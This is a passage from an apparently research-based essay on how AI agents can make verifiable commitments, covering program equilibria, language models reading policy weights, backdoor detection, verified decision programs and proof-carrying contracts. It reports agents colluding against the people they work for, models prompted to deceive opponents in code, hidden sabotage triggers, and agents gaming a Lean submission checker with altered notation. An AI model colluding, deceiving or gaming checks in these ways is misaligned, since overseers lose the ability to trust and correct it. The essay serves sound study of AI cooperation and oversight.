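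Knowing more about B's network therefore doesn't necessarily help A predict what it will do. A could learn who trained the network, on what data and with which code, and still not know whether it will carry the parcels. The certificate includes the one fact A needs, though it reveals much less about the network.

### Threats and extortion

A verifier can prove that a network will carry out a threat as easily as that it will keep a promise. A could certify a network that refuses all of B's parcels unless B pays 100 a week. The formula has the same form as a promise to carry them, and if A can no longer change the network, B has good reason to believe the threat.

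B can try to remove the reward for threatening by certifying that its decision to pay doesn't depend on any threat it receives. This is the non-interference property, with the threat as the secret input. If A sees the certificate before binding itself to a threat, it will gain nothing by threatening and may lose B's business. But if A has already bound itself, the certificate comes too late and both companies lose.

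The agents may then race to commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how one agent might commit early to a high demand, and how the other might deliberately stop receiving messages so that the demand cannot influence it. Since each can reason this way, they may end up bound to incompatible demands, such as 70% for one and 50% for the other. The post therefore doesn't assume that such agents will reach an equilibrium. It notes that conditional commitments give them more options than making a rigid demand or giving in to whoever commits first. For instance, an agent could commit to accept any even split and refuse anything worse. This helps only if the other agent learns of the commitment before binding itself.

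Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. Sellers who promise to match each other's prices can all keep charging what a monopolist would, at their customers' expense. Levine warns that agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for, and Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their experiments as a model of such collusion. Their results imply that an overseer who wants two agents to check each other's work should limit what each can learn about the other.

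### Too many equilibria

Conditional programs can support many different deals. Tennenholtz proved that every outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure against the others' harshest response is the result of some program equilibrium. For the delivery companies, that minimum is 1. Suppose A always carries and B carries only 40% of the time. A gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If B's program stops carrying whenever A submits anything else, A does best to accept, because it would otherwise get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so being able to make conditional promises doesn't guarantee cooperation.

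Similarity narrows the choice of equilibrium in some games. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that if a game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, provided the measure of difference meets certain conditions. The delivery game is symmetric, but its actions don't add fixed amounts, because leaving the other's parcels gains a company 2 if the other carries and 1 if it doesn't. Real companies also have different vans and routes, so their deals will seldom be symmetric.

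Competition may also favour cooperation. With full transparency, every population that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with the eight programs ended in full cooperation. But this result depends on successful programs spreading over many encounters, which doesn't happen when two companies negotiate a single deal.

However, A and B can agree on an even exchange before either certifies anything, and have their software accept only certificates for those terms. If one company publishes other terms, the other won't carry its parcels. People already bargain over fair terms without proofs, so the certificates only have to stop either side from backing out afterwards. The companies can exclude threats from the acceptable terms in the same way, but A could still bind itself to a threat outside the agreement and make sure B hears about it.

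## Whether learned agents can read each other's policies

The certificates require a proof about each network, and for many networks no verifier can supply one. B could instead give A's agent its weights or code to study. A's agent would then predict what B's policy will do, and could be wrong. Suppose one in twenty of the policies it judges trustworthy breaks the promise. A can tolerate that if its payoff from a broken promise is −10, but not if it is −100.

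### Reading small recurrent networks

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested how well a language model can read policies for repeated games, in which the same two players meet many times. Each policy was a recurrent network with 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights. Its only inputs were the other player's last move and a flag for the first round, so its hidden state had to carry any other information about earlier play. The language model, a mid-size open-weight model from DeepSeek, answered in a single reply, without using tools or running the network.

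Every network that the model had to read implemented a small state machine. Tit-for-tat, for example, has two states, "carry" and "leave". It starts in "carry" and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger has the same two states but never returns to "carry" after entering "leave", so a partner that misses one delivery by accident can't regain its cooperation. Simple statistics of the weights cannot distinguish these two policies.

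Crayton set four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to produce | Test | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The network's action after each of 15 histories | All 15 are right | 34 of 36 |
| Read | The state machine behind the network | It acts like the network after every history of up to ten moves | 62 of 66 |
| Write | The best policy against a described mix of opponents | Its value equals the computed optimum | 20 of 20 as a state machine, 13 of 20 with every weight written out |
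| Repair | A correction to a network with one altered output | Its value equals the computed optimum | 4 of 18 |

In the reading task, 61 of the 62 correct machines were identical to the original except for the numbering of their states. It made no measurable difference whether a program had written the weights directly, had then shuffled and rescaled the hidden units, or had trained the network in the usual way. In the worst misreading, the model described a two-state policy as a 36-state machine that matched the policy for two rounds and was wrong afterwards.

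Repair went much worse. The correction needed changes to two weights, and the model typically changed one. Crayton suspected that the prompt was to blame, because it said the network had been "changed in one output". With the number removed, the model typically changed two weights, but succeeded in only 2 of 18 attempts because it also had to choose the right values. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for the same kind of skill, also found that models can write small control networks but lack the precision to repair them.

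A may need to notice a fault in B's network, though it doesn't need to repair it. The model succeeded in only 5 of 18 attempts to name the first round in which the altered network goes wrong. Finding a fault is harder than reading a policy, since the model also has to work out what a correct policy would have done.

### What exact checking adds

Most experiments with game-playing networks score a policy by its average result over a sample of games, which cannot separate a policy that is right from one that was lucky. Crayton's games are small enough to compute the exact value of any policy. If the agent faces opponent i with probability pᵢ, the value is

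V = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ × (payoff in round t against opponent i),

where δ = 0.9 is the probability that the game continues after each round. A standard algorithm finds the highest possible V. On 17 of the 20 writing problems no well-known strategy reaches it, so the model could not have succeeded there by recalling tit-for-tat from a textbook.

In the reading task, the exact test compares the language model's machine with the network after every possible history of up to ten moves, which makes 2,047 histories (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024). A could run the same comparison on B's network. A would then not have to trust the language model, because a misreading within those rounds would show up as a mismatch.

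A doesn't need the language model for a deal of up to eleven rounds, because the 2,047 runs already give the network's action in every situation that can arise. A deal of 50 rounds has about 10¹⁵ possible histories, and the state machine becomes useful there because it also predicts the later rounds. But the prediction holds only if the network keeps following the machine. A network that counts rounds and defects in the twelfth would match "always carry" on all 2,047 histories.

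To rule this out, A could ask a verifier to prove that each state of the machine corresponds to a region of the network's hidden states, and that every step leads from one region to the region for the machine's next state. Together, these regions would form an invariant like those Hosseini and colleagues used for recurrent networks. Crayton did not attempt this, but it seems promising because the language model would guess the structure, which is hard for verifiers to do, and the verifier would check the guess.

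For networks this small, access to the weights isn't essential either. Crayton also ran a simple search that was given the number of states and could only query the network for its moves. It recovered 5 of 8 machines after 16 queries and all 8 after 256.

### Larger networks

Crayton's experiment followed one by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools, the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and asked which game the network had learned. Astra named the right game for all four networks. It also repaired a network that drives a simulated car, and the repaired network succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. As Crayton points out, the repair prompt included the failing network's score and a recording of one attempt, whereas the model in Crayton's experiment had to find the fault from the weights and a description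 of the game.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) separates the well-measured results from the anecdotes. Four correct names is a small sample, and the prompt gave much of the answer away by labelling the inputs "agent", "obstacles" and so on. Astra also failed all four times to tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (flattered its users), a question closer to what A wants to know about B.

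Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the naming test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and Astra was right 12 times out of 12. They then trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it located all nine holes but inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still. Most of what Astra recovered came from the first layer, which shows where on the board each kind of object appears. But a partner needs to know which action the network takes and when.

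Familiar patterns can also mislead a language model. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on individual layers but guessed what its findings meant from well-known image datasets. It mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one trained on animal pictures. When Ahmed changed the order of a classifier's outputs, the model still grouped them correctly but misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted. A's agent might likewise notice something that resembles tit-for-tat in B's network and guess the rest of the policy from what it already knows about that strategy.

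Networks written by a language model are much easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues had two models independently translate it into ordinary code, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. B could make its policy readable this way, but it might as well hand over the code instead.

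The most encouraging results come from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), in which Astra could write and run its own programs to analyse small networks. It passed all 448 tests where the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 that depended on how the network handles real data that Astra had not seen. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on an assumption without checking it properly.

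Whether B's network satisfies a promise over a stated input domain is a question of the first kind. In one of the tasks, the model must determine whether two networks agree for all values of 16 inputs between −1 and 1. It has to supply either an input on which they differ or a certificate of agreement that a program can check, and producing such a certificate is a form of neural network verification.

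These abilities are also improving fast. On 30 of the hardest tests, Astra passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. But the networks were small by design. B also has more reason to keep its weights private as other agents get better at reading them. In one test, Astra used numbers stored in a photo classifier to reconstruct how the colours in the classifier's training photographs varied together.

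### Programs written to be read

Code is easier to read than weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how language models play program games like Tennenholtz's. It first tests whether models understand such programs. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds with a player that always cooperates.

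The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced every other name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. Newer models would probably score higher. Since names and comments contribute so little, A can strip them before its agent reads B's code, which removes one easy way to mislead the agent.

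The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs, and A could do the same. Reading is more useful for questions that a few runs can't settle, such as what B's program does against every program A might submit.

In the main experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs for each other over ten stages. At each stage the two programs played ten rounds, with the same payoffs as the delivery companies. Before writing its next program, each model saw the other's previous one and the results so far. The models had one of three instructions:

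- **Cooperative:** maximise your score, but cooperate where possible and don't deceive.
- **Selfish:** maximise your score.
- **Deceptive:** maximise your score and mislead the other player where that helps.

The cooperative models mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the other program's logic. The selfish models wrote defences but also tried to exploit weaknesses. The deceptive models tried exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant mainly to mislead. Even so, the deceptive models did not earn much more than their opponents.

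The researchers also calculated what would happen in a large population if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and if one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. In that game, the selfish models displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive ones.

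These results are weaker evidence about commitment than they seem. The programs analysed each other's code mainly in the first stage. Later they relied on the record of moves, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. Most of the later cooperation therefore seems to have come from repeated play, which the delivery companies cannot count on in a single large deal.

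The experiment also did not measure whether one model could detect another's deception by reading its code. The deceptive models had to describe their trick in a private plan and keep it out of the visible code. GPT-4o, which classified the programs, could read that plan, but the opponent could not.

### Policies written in response to other policies

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use readable code to solve a problem in training. An agent learns more easily if it knows its partner's current policy, but a list of weights conveys that policy poorly because the list is long and many different lists describe the same behaviour. For instance, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the list but not the network's behaviour.

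Lin and colleagues therefore write each policy as a program and let a language model improve it:

1. The model reads the partner's program, which stays fixed for now.
2. It writes a program that should do as well as possible with that partner.
3. The two programs play, and the model receives the payoffs and a report of any errors in the code.
4. It revises its program, and then the partner's program gets its turn.

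The method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid must cooperate to collect food. It also avoids the circularity of two agents each waiting to predict the other, because one program always stays fixed while the other changes.

In a coordination game, both players want their choices to match, so neither gains by misleading the other about its policy. The results show that a language model can adapt one program to another, but not that it would notice if the other program's author had planned to cheat.

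### When somebody is hiding something

Nearly all the networks and programs in these experiments were built only to play a game or sort images. Goworek and colleagues ran one of the few tests involving hidden behavior. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters and sabotaged some of them to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra had to pick the sabotaged model out of a pair by reading the weights, without running any code.

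| What Astra had to find | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model sabotaged throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model sabotaged after training | 7 of 10 |
| An add-on that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An add-on with a secret trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Guessing would give at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of detection. Astra never found a trigger or described what a sabotaged model would do. A would lack two advantages that Astra had, knowing that one of the two models was bad and having the other for comparison.

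Even if agents get better at reading each other's policies, the problem will not disappear entirely. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, whoever does the training can hide behaviour that no inspection will reliably detect, even with access to every weight.

Unlike a failed search for faults, a sound proof over the whole input domain doesn't depend on how well A searched compared with how well B hid the fault. If B had hidden a temptation between 0 and 1 at which the signing agent defects, the verifier could not have proved a minimum score of 0.5, even if nobody suspected B or knew where to look.

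This is compatible with the theorem, but it means that proofs will be unavailable for some networks. Suppose that every test passes honestly trained networks and sabotaged ones at rates that differ by at most one percentage point. A sound verifier never proves the promise for a sabotaged network, because the promise is false there. Since the verifier is itself a test, it can prove the promise for at most 1% of the honest networks. The other honest networks may satisfy the promise without anyone being able to prove it, or they may violate it on some unknown input.

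An honest company should therefore avoid such networks. If B offers only its weights for inspection, A can still accept a small deal, much as it would after a few clean trials. But A should refuse a deal involving the vaccine, however harmless the network looks.

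## Agents whose decision rule is a checkable program

B can also avoid opaque networks by letting a short program make the decisions. Suppose its agent uses a decision tree, which asks a series of questions that each compare one input with a number:

1. Is less than a fifth of the van empty? If so, leave the parcel.
2. Does the parcel weigh 20 kg or more? If so, leave it.
3. Otherwise, load it.

Each path through a decision tree covers a box of inputs and ends in one action. To check B's promise to load light parcels whenever the van is a fifth empty, A only has to confirm that no box ending in "leave" overlaps the inputs the promise covers. A tree with 1,000 end points needs at most 1,000 comparisons, whereas each extra neuron in a ReLU network can double the number of cases.

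This tree only keeps the promise. B also wants a rule that earns money, which is harder to find. Training improves a network through many tiny changes to its weights, but a small change to a program's conditions can alter its behaviour abruptly. The early methods therefore trained a network first and used it to guide the search for a program.

### Extracting a program from a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a method on a simulated racing car:

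1. Train a network to drive.
2. Write a template that limits what form the program can take.
3. Record the situations the network meets on a lap and what it does in each.
4. Search the template for a program whose actions are as close as possible to the network's.
5. Let the program drive, add the situations it gets into, look up what the network would do there, and search again. Stop when the program no longer improves.

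Step 5 is essential because a program that strays from the network's path around the track soon reaches situations the network never encountered. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish a race. Without the network, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one in twelve hours.

The resulting program for acceleration uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise. The program was slower than the network, but it finished on four tracks it had not trained on, and the network crashed on all four.

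Verma and colleagues proved that when the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one moment to the next. They also proved limits on the steering and acceleration commands, but these were looser than the simulator's own limits. Neither result shows that the car stays on the track.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, proved safety for all time by searching for a program and an invariant together. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, they found the program

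force = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular speed.

The invariant is a function E of the pendulum's state. E is positive in every unsafe state, zero or less in every starting state, and never rises from one step to the next. E therefore never becomes positive, so the pendulum never falls.

If the proof fails, the method shrinks the set of starting states until it succeeds, then looks for another formula to cover the states left out. With a stricter limit on the pendulum's swing, the method needed three formulas, and the final program selects one of them depending on the state. Zhu and colleagues found programs for all 15 of their control tasks, which had 2 to 18 variables, and proved them safe. This took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes per task. The guide networks broke the safety rule in eight of the tasks.

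### What a program costs in performance

More recent work mostly uses decision trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares several networks with trees copied from them. The table combines some of its results with those of the earlier methods.

| Task | Measure | Network | Program or tree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, easier track | Lap time (lower is better) | 54 s | 62 s | Verma and colleagues |
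| Racing, harder track | Lap time | 110 s | 159 s | Verma and colleagues |
| Controlling a motor | Steps to settle (lower is better) | 11.9 | 12.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Steps to settle | 681 | 1,913 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Simulated running robot | Score (higher is better) | 8,898 | 5,023 | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* |
| Landing a spacecraft | Score | 149 | 233 | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* |

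The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly two thirds, and the landing tree even beat its network. (In the figures from Zhu and colleagues, the network had the program standing by to override it.)

B can compare this loss with the gain from the deal. With the standard payoffs, cooperation earns B 3 instead of 1. Suppose a program earns B c less per round than the network would. If A would not have trusted the network, B still gains from using the program as long as c is below 2. For a loading rule with three inputs, c is probably far below 2.

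### Proofs over many steps

Even a simple decision rule can be hard to verify over many steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with decision trees trained directly, without a neural network to guide them. Its verifier tracks boxes of possible states from step to step. At each step, it splits every box into pieces within which the tree chooses a single action, so the number of pieces can grow quickly. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, the method traces it back several steps and trains the tree further from there.

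In one task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the original trees could be proved to succeed from every starting position. After further training that used the failures the verifier had found, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 when the training ignored those failures. The average score also rose.

Balancing a pole on a cart was harder. Further training raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, out of a target of 200, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree reached the target, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

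The same experiments show that a high average score doesn't prove a tree will never fail. One tree had a nearly perfect average, but when König and colleagues tested it from 100 million random starting positions, it failed from 12 of them.

### When the program is only a copy

B may be tempted to show A a proof about the program while the better-performing network still makes the decisions. A should refuse because the network can act differently from the program, as *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) shows. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to steer a team of simulated drones that exchange messages, then copied each network into a decision tree. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, and their calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%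 per flight.

A flight has up to 200 steps, and the tree and the network may disagree at each of them. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a collision, so the limit for the networks is

0.3% + 200 × 2.1% ≈ 420%,

which is no limit at all. If the disagreements were independent, about 99% of full-length flights would contain at least one. In 10,000 simulated flights the networks collided 0.2% of the time, which is reassuring, but it is a test result and has the usual weaknesses of one. Even the figure for the trees relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. If B wants credit for a proof about a tree, the tree has to make the decisions.

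A proof can show that a very small network computes the same function as a program. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained networks with at most 12 hidden neurons on relations such as "has a father" or "can be reached within six steps". A checker computes limits on the output for each logical case. One network outputs about −8.4 for anyone without a father and 15.4 for anyone with one, so it computes "has a father" exactly, for families of any size.

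On the ten main tasks, 74 of 100 attempts ended in such a proof. Later networks could use earlier ones as building blocks, although only 2 of 10 attempts at the six-step relation succeeded. But the checker needs the correct formula in advance, and a company that already has the formula could run it instead of the network.

### Transformer programs

Bargaining agents need decision rules that work on a record of any length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program is a list of rules that are evaluated at every position in a text. Each rule produces a number or a true/false value, and it can count how many positions so far meet a condition.

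Suppose the companies keep a record in which "a" stands for a parcel that A has carried for B and "b" for one that B has carried for A. B's conditional promise then takes two rules:

owed = (number of a's so far) − (number of b's so far)

carry = (0 < owed)

Jiang and colleagues verify a program by translating it into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that has good automatic provers. The prover can show that two programs agree on every text of any length, or that one accepts only texts that the other accepts. No method can settle every such question, so the prover sometimes runs out of time.

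They also search for programs automatically. The search changes one rule at a time, usually keeps changes that reduce the number of errors, and occasionally accepts a worse program so that it doesn't get stuck. Whenever the prover finds a text on which the program is wrong, the search adds that text to its examples. Jiang and colleagues tried two tasks on 18 sets of texts, such as those with balanced brackets or with more a's than b's, and allowed five minutes for each:

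| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Find a small program that provably does the same as a given one | 15 of 18 |
| Find a program that fits 1,000 examples and provably stays within a given rule | 11 of 18 |

The second task resembles B's problem, where the promise is the rule and profitable decisions are the examples. However, the programs are tiny; the one for balanced brackets has four rules.

C-RASP also can't express some simple conditions, such as whether the number of a's is even, so B couldn't use that test to carry every second parcel A offers. It could get the same result by carrying a parcel whenever twice the number it has already carried is less than the number A has offered.

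The search built all of these programs from examples, and none came from a trained transformer. The method therefore gives B a new rule it can check, but no information about a language model B already uses.

### Mixed proofs with Vehicle

B can also keep a network for one part of the agent and prove the rest by other means. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. It works well for ordinary software and the laws of motion but badly for networks of more than a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers have the opposite strengths. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses each for the part it handles well.

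Their example is a car on a straight road that runs from −3 to 3 metres across, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor that measures the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. A network f receives the latest reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The verifier has to prove one small lemma:

if x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25, then |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

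The proof assistant handles the rest. At each step,

new position = old position + velocity + wind.

The velocity before the network's correction is the car's last movement minus the wind at that time. Substituting this gives

next position = [f(x, y) + 2x − y] − 2 × (error in x) + (error in y) + (change in wind).

The first part is less than 1.25 in size, and the other three are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The next position is therefore less than 3 metres from the centre, and the next reading is within 3.25. The lemma then applies again, so the car stays on the road forever. Tools that track the car and the network together step by step usually cover only a limited time.

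The two halves of the proof use different units. The network's inputs run from 0 to 1, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lemma becomes two unfamiliar-looking inequalities for the verifier. Someone translating it by hand could easily prove the wrong thing. Vehicle generates both versions of the lemma from one description, along with a target for training.

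The network can be fairly large. *Vehicle* (2022), an early version of the work, used one with more than 20,000 neurons, though according to the paper the task needed far fewer.

The same approach could support a promise that lasts for years. Suppose A carries at most one of B's parcels each morning, and a verifier proves that B's network loads one of A's parcels in the afternoon whenever A has carried five more parcels for B than B has carried for A. If A is at most four ahead one evening, it is at most five ahead by noon the next day and at most four ahead again by evening. A is therefore never owed more than four parcels overnight, as long as A has parcels to send and B's van carries what the network loads.

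This argument holds for any network that satisfies the lemma, so A can check the argument before B has trained anything. If B later retrains its network, it only has to run the verifier again.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to four proof assistants and applies it to a network that chooses drug doses. The network has five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The lemma is that the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds a safe limit, much like B's rule that its next bid must fit within the remaining budget. A proof of about 1,200 lines uses this lemma to show that the modelled patient never receives an overdose if the doses are far enough apart.

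The proof assistant does not check the verifier's work. In two of the four versions, it only confirms that the network file hasn't changed since the verifier approved it. So A has to trust both Vehicle and the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues expect verifiers that output checkable proofs to remove this weakness. The mismatch between real numbers and computer arithmetic is also unresolved.

### Drafting with a network and deciding with a program

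Programs suit commitments well. Agent A can read a short program, and a proof about it is more likely to fit within a length limit. A program can also compute with whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

The main objection is that programs have matched networks only on narrow tasks. In the control tasks, the agent receives only a few meaningful numbers, and Verma and colleagues left image inputs for future work. A tree that copies a complicated network can also become too large to read. Each tree for the five-drone team had about 1,800 branching points, although a computer could still check it.

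B could combine the two by letting a language model read messages and draft replies while a small program decides whether to carry. A proof about the program then covers only the decision. Suppose A writes that it has carried twelve of B's parcels, and the language model enters two into the program. If B has carried five of A's, the program calculates that B owes nothing and leaves the next parcel in the depot, as its rules require. B can prevent this by having the program take the count from a record that both companies sign.

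The language model's messages are harder to deal with. The model might send A a promise that the vaccine will travel in a refrigerated van, although the program has no rule about refrigeration. A can rely on the program to load the vaccine but needs other evidence that the vaccine will stay cold.

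## Checking each action instead of the network

With a verified network or a short program, A trusts B's agent because the rule it uses to decide has been checked. Another design checks each action before it takes effect, without examining that rule. For example, the shared account for spare parts could pay a bid only if it comes with a proof that total spending stays within 2,000. It would then not matter to A whether a network, a language model or an employee chose the bid.

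### Proof-carrying code and shields

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997. Suppose a computer receives a program from a stranger and must not let it read other people's data. The program's author attaches a proof that the program never does this. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must show, then checks the proof step by step. The author may have needed weeks to find the proof, but checking it is routine, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the author.

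A shield blocks an agent's action if it could lead to a violation. The backup programs that could override Zhu and colleagues' networks worked this way. The shield itself has to check whether an action is safe, so someone must work out beforehand which actions are safe in which situations. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a car. A crash is easy to define, but it is much harder to identify every situation in which braking or steering leads to one.

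Their own system combines the two ideas. The parties write down what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each action keeps it true.

### The parts of a contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency, whose AI agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

Formally, a contract has six parts, (Σ, C, View, T, ctrl, stop):

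| Part | Meaning | Travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | The possible states of the records that matter | Bookings, money committed, hotel ratings, recipients of the passport, visa status, date |
| C | The clauses, which must hold at every moment | At most 2,000 EUR committed, including fees; every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10; the passport goes only to the consulate |
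| View | What the agent may see of the state | The task records and messages, but not the contents of the passport |
| T | The tools the agent may use | Rate a hotel, book, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| ctrl | A step that the system runs by itself | Starts the contract; ends it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out |
| stop | A test for whether the contract is inactive | True before the start and after the end |

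The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both parties use attestation to check which software is running. The Airlock also holds the passport file, and it keeps 300 EUR in escrow that the agency receives if it completes the job. The agent can ask the Airlock to send the file to the consulate but never receives it.

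Each tool comes with a model, D, of what it can do. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, could pass through or end in state s′. The model must include changes that other people cause during the call, such as a new message or a cancelled room. It must cover every state that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

Before a call runs, the agent has to prove a statement about every active state s that satisfies the clauses and is consistent with what the agent sees:

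- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

If the check didn't require at least one outcome, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, much as a property with an empty input domain does.

The Airlock writes this statement itself, because an agent that could choose the wording, or even the notation, could prove something trivial that looks like the real requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already used altered notation this way to exploit a submission system for Lean, the proof assistant that the Airlock uses.

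Finding a proof takes time, and the records may change in the meantime. Each request therefore has a limit on how many control steps can pass before it expires, and the proof has to cover every state those steps could produce. If the request expires, the agent must start again from newer records.

### One booking refused and one accepted

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission, for one night at up to 260 EUR. The price is well within the budget, but the call could result in a booking at a hotel with no recorded rating of 7 or more. The statement the agent must prove is therefore false, so a sound checker will reject any attempted proof.

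The agent then asks for a rating. The family and the agency have agreed on an "expert", a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. The expert rates the Belvedere 5. The agent asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records each verdict and returns it when the agent repeats the question.

Next, the agent gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and tries to book it for 900 EUR. The call can either leave the records unchanged, or add the booking and raise the committed total from 0 to 900. Both states satisfy the clauses, since 900 is below 2,000, 8 is above 7, and nobody new receives the passport. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room.

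For the budget alone, a call that commits up to q when the total is already b needs a proof that

b + q ≤ 2,000.

A fixed limit of 600 EUR per night could also protect the budget, since three nights would then cost at most 1,800. But it would refuse the Aurora even if the other two nights cost 500 each, for a total of 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule using the same models and the same view of the records can be more permissive than theirs. An agent may still be unable to find a proof for a safe call.

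The total counts commitments, because charges may arrive later. The payment tool records the limit for a payment before it sends the instruction to the payment provider. If the provider respects that limit,

amount charged ≤ limit sent ≤ amount recorded

holds for every payment at every moment. This would solve the problem of the two auctions that took the spare-parts account to 2,100. With 1,900 committed, the first bid of 100 brings the total to 2,000, and no proof exists for the second. The drawback is that this ledger never lowers an entry, so a losing bid would go on using up the budget. The companies would need another tool that cancels a payment instruction and releases the money safely.

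### Waiting, payment and termination

A contract can also break while the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that rents computers by the minute. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow, h the time needed to shut the computers down, and B the budget. The clause is

b + rh ≤ B,

which always keeps enough money for the shutdown. If control waits p minutes between checks, it may do so only while b + r(p + h) ≤ B. With a budget of 2,000, a rate of 10 per minute, a five-minute shutdown and ten-minute waits, control has to act once the bill passes 1,850. It can stop the computers and let the contract continue, or end the contract.

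The travel contract ends successfully when the agent calls the "settle" tool with a proof that the family has rooms for all three nights and a visa. The Airlock then pays the agency 300 EUR without asking the family. The agent can't supply this proof while the visa is pending. If the consulate refuses the visa or time runs out, the family gets the 300 EUR back. So neither side has to act first and hope the other follows.

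### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The clauses work like an invariant. The control step may start the contract only in a state that satisfies them, and every later step by the agent or the system begins in such a state and continues to satisfy them throughout.

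Another theorem shows that a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it settles after a proof of the goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If it has a deadline, settlement or termination must begin by then. Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean.

All this depends on seven assumptions, and each can fail in its own way:

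| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
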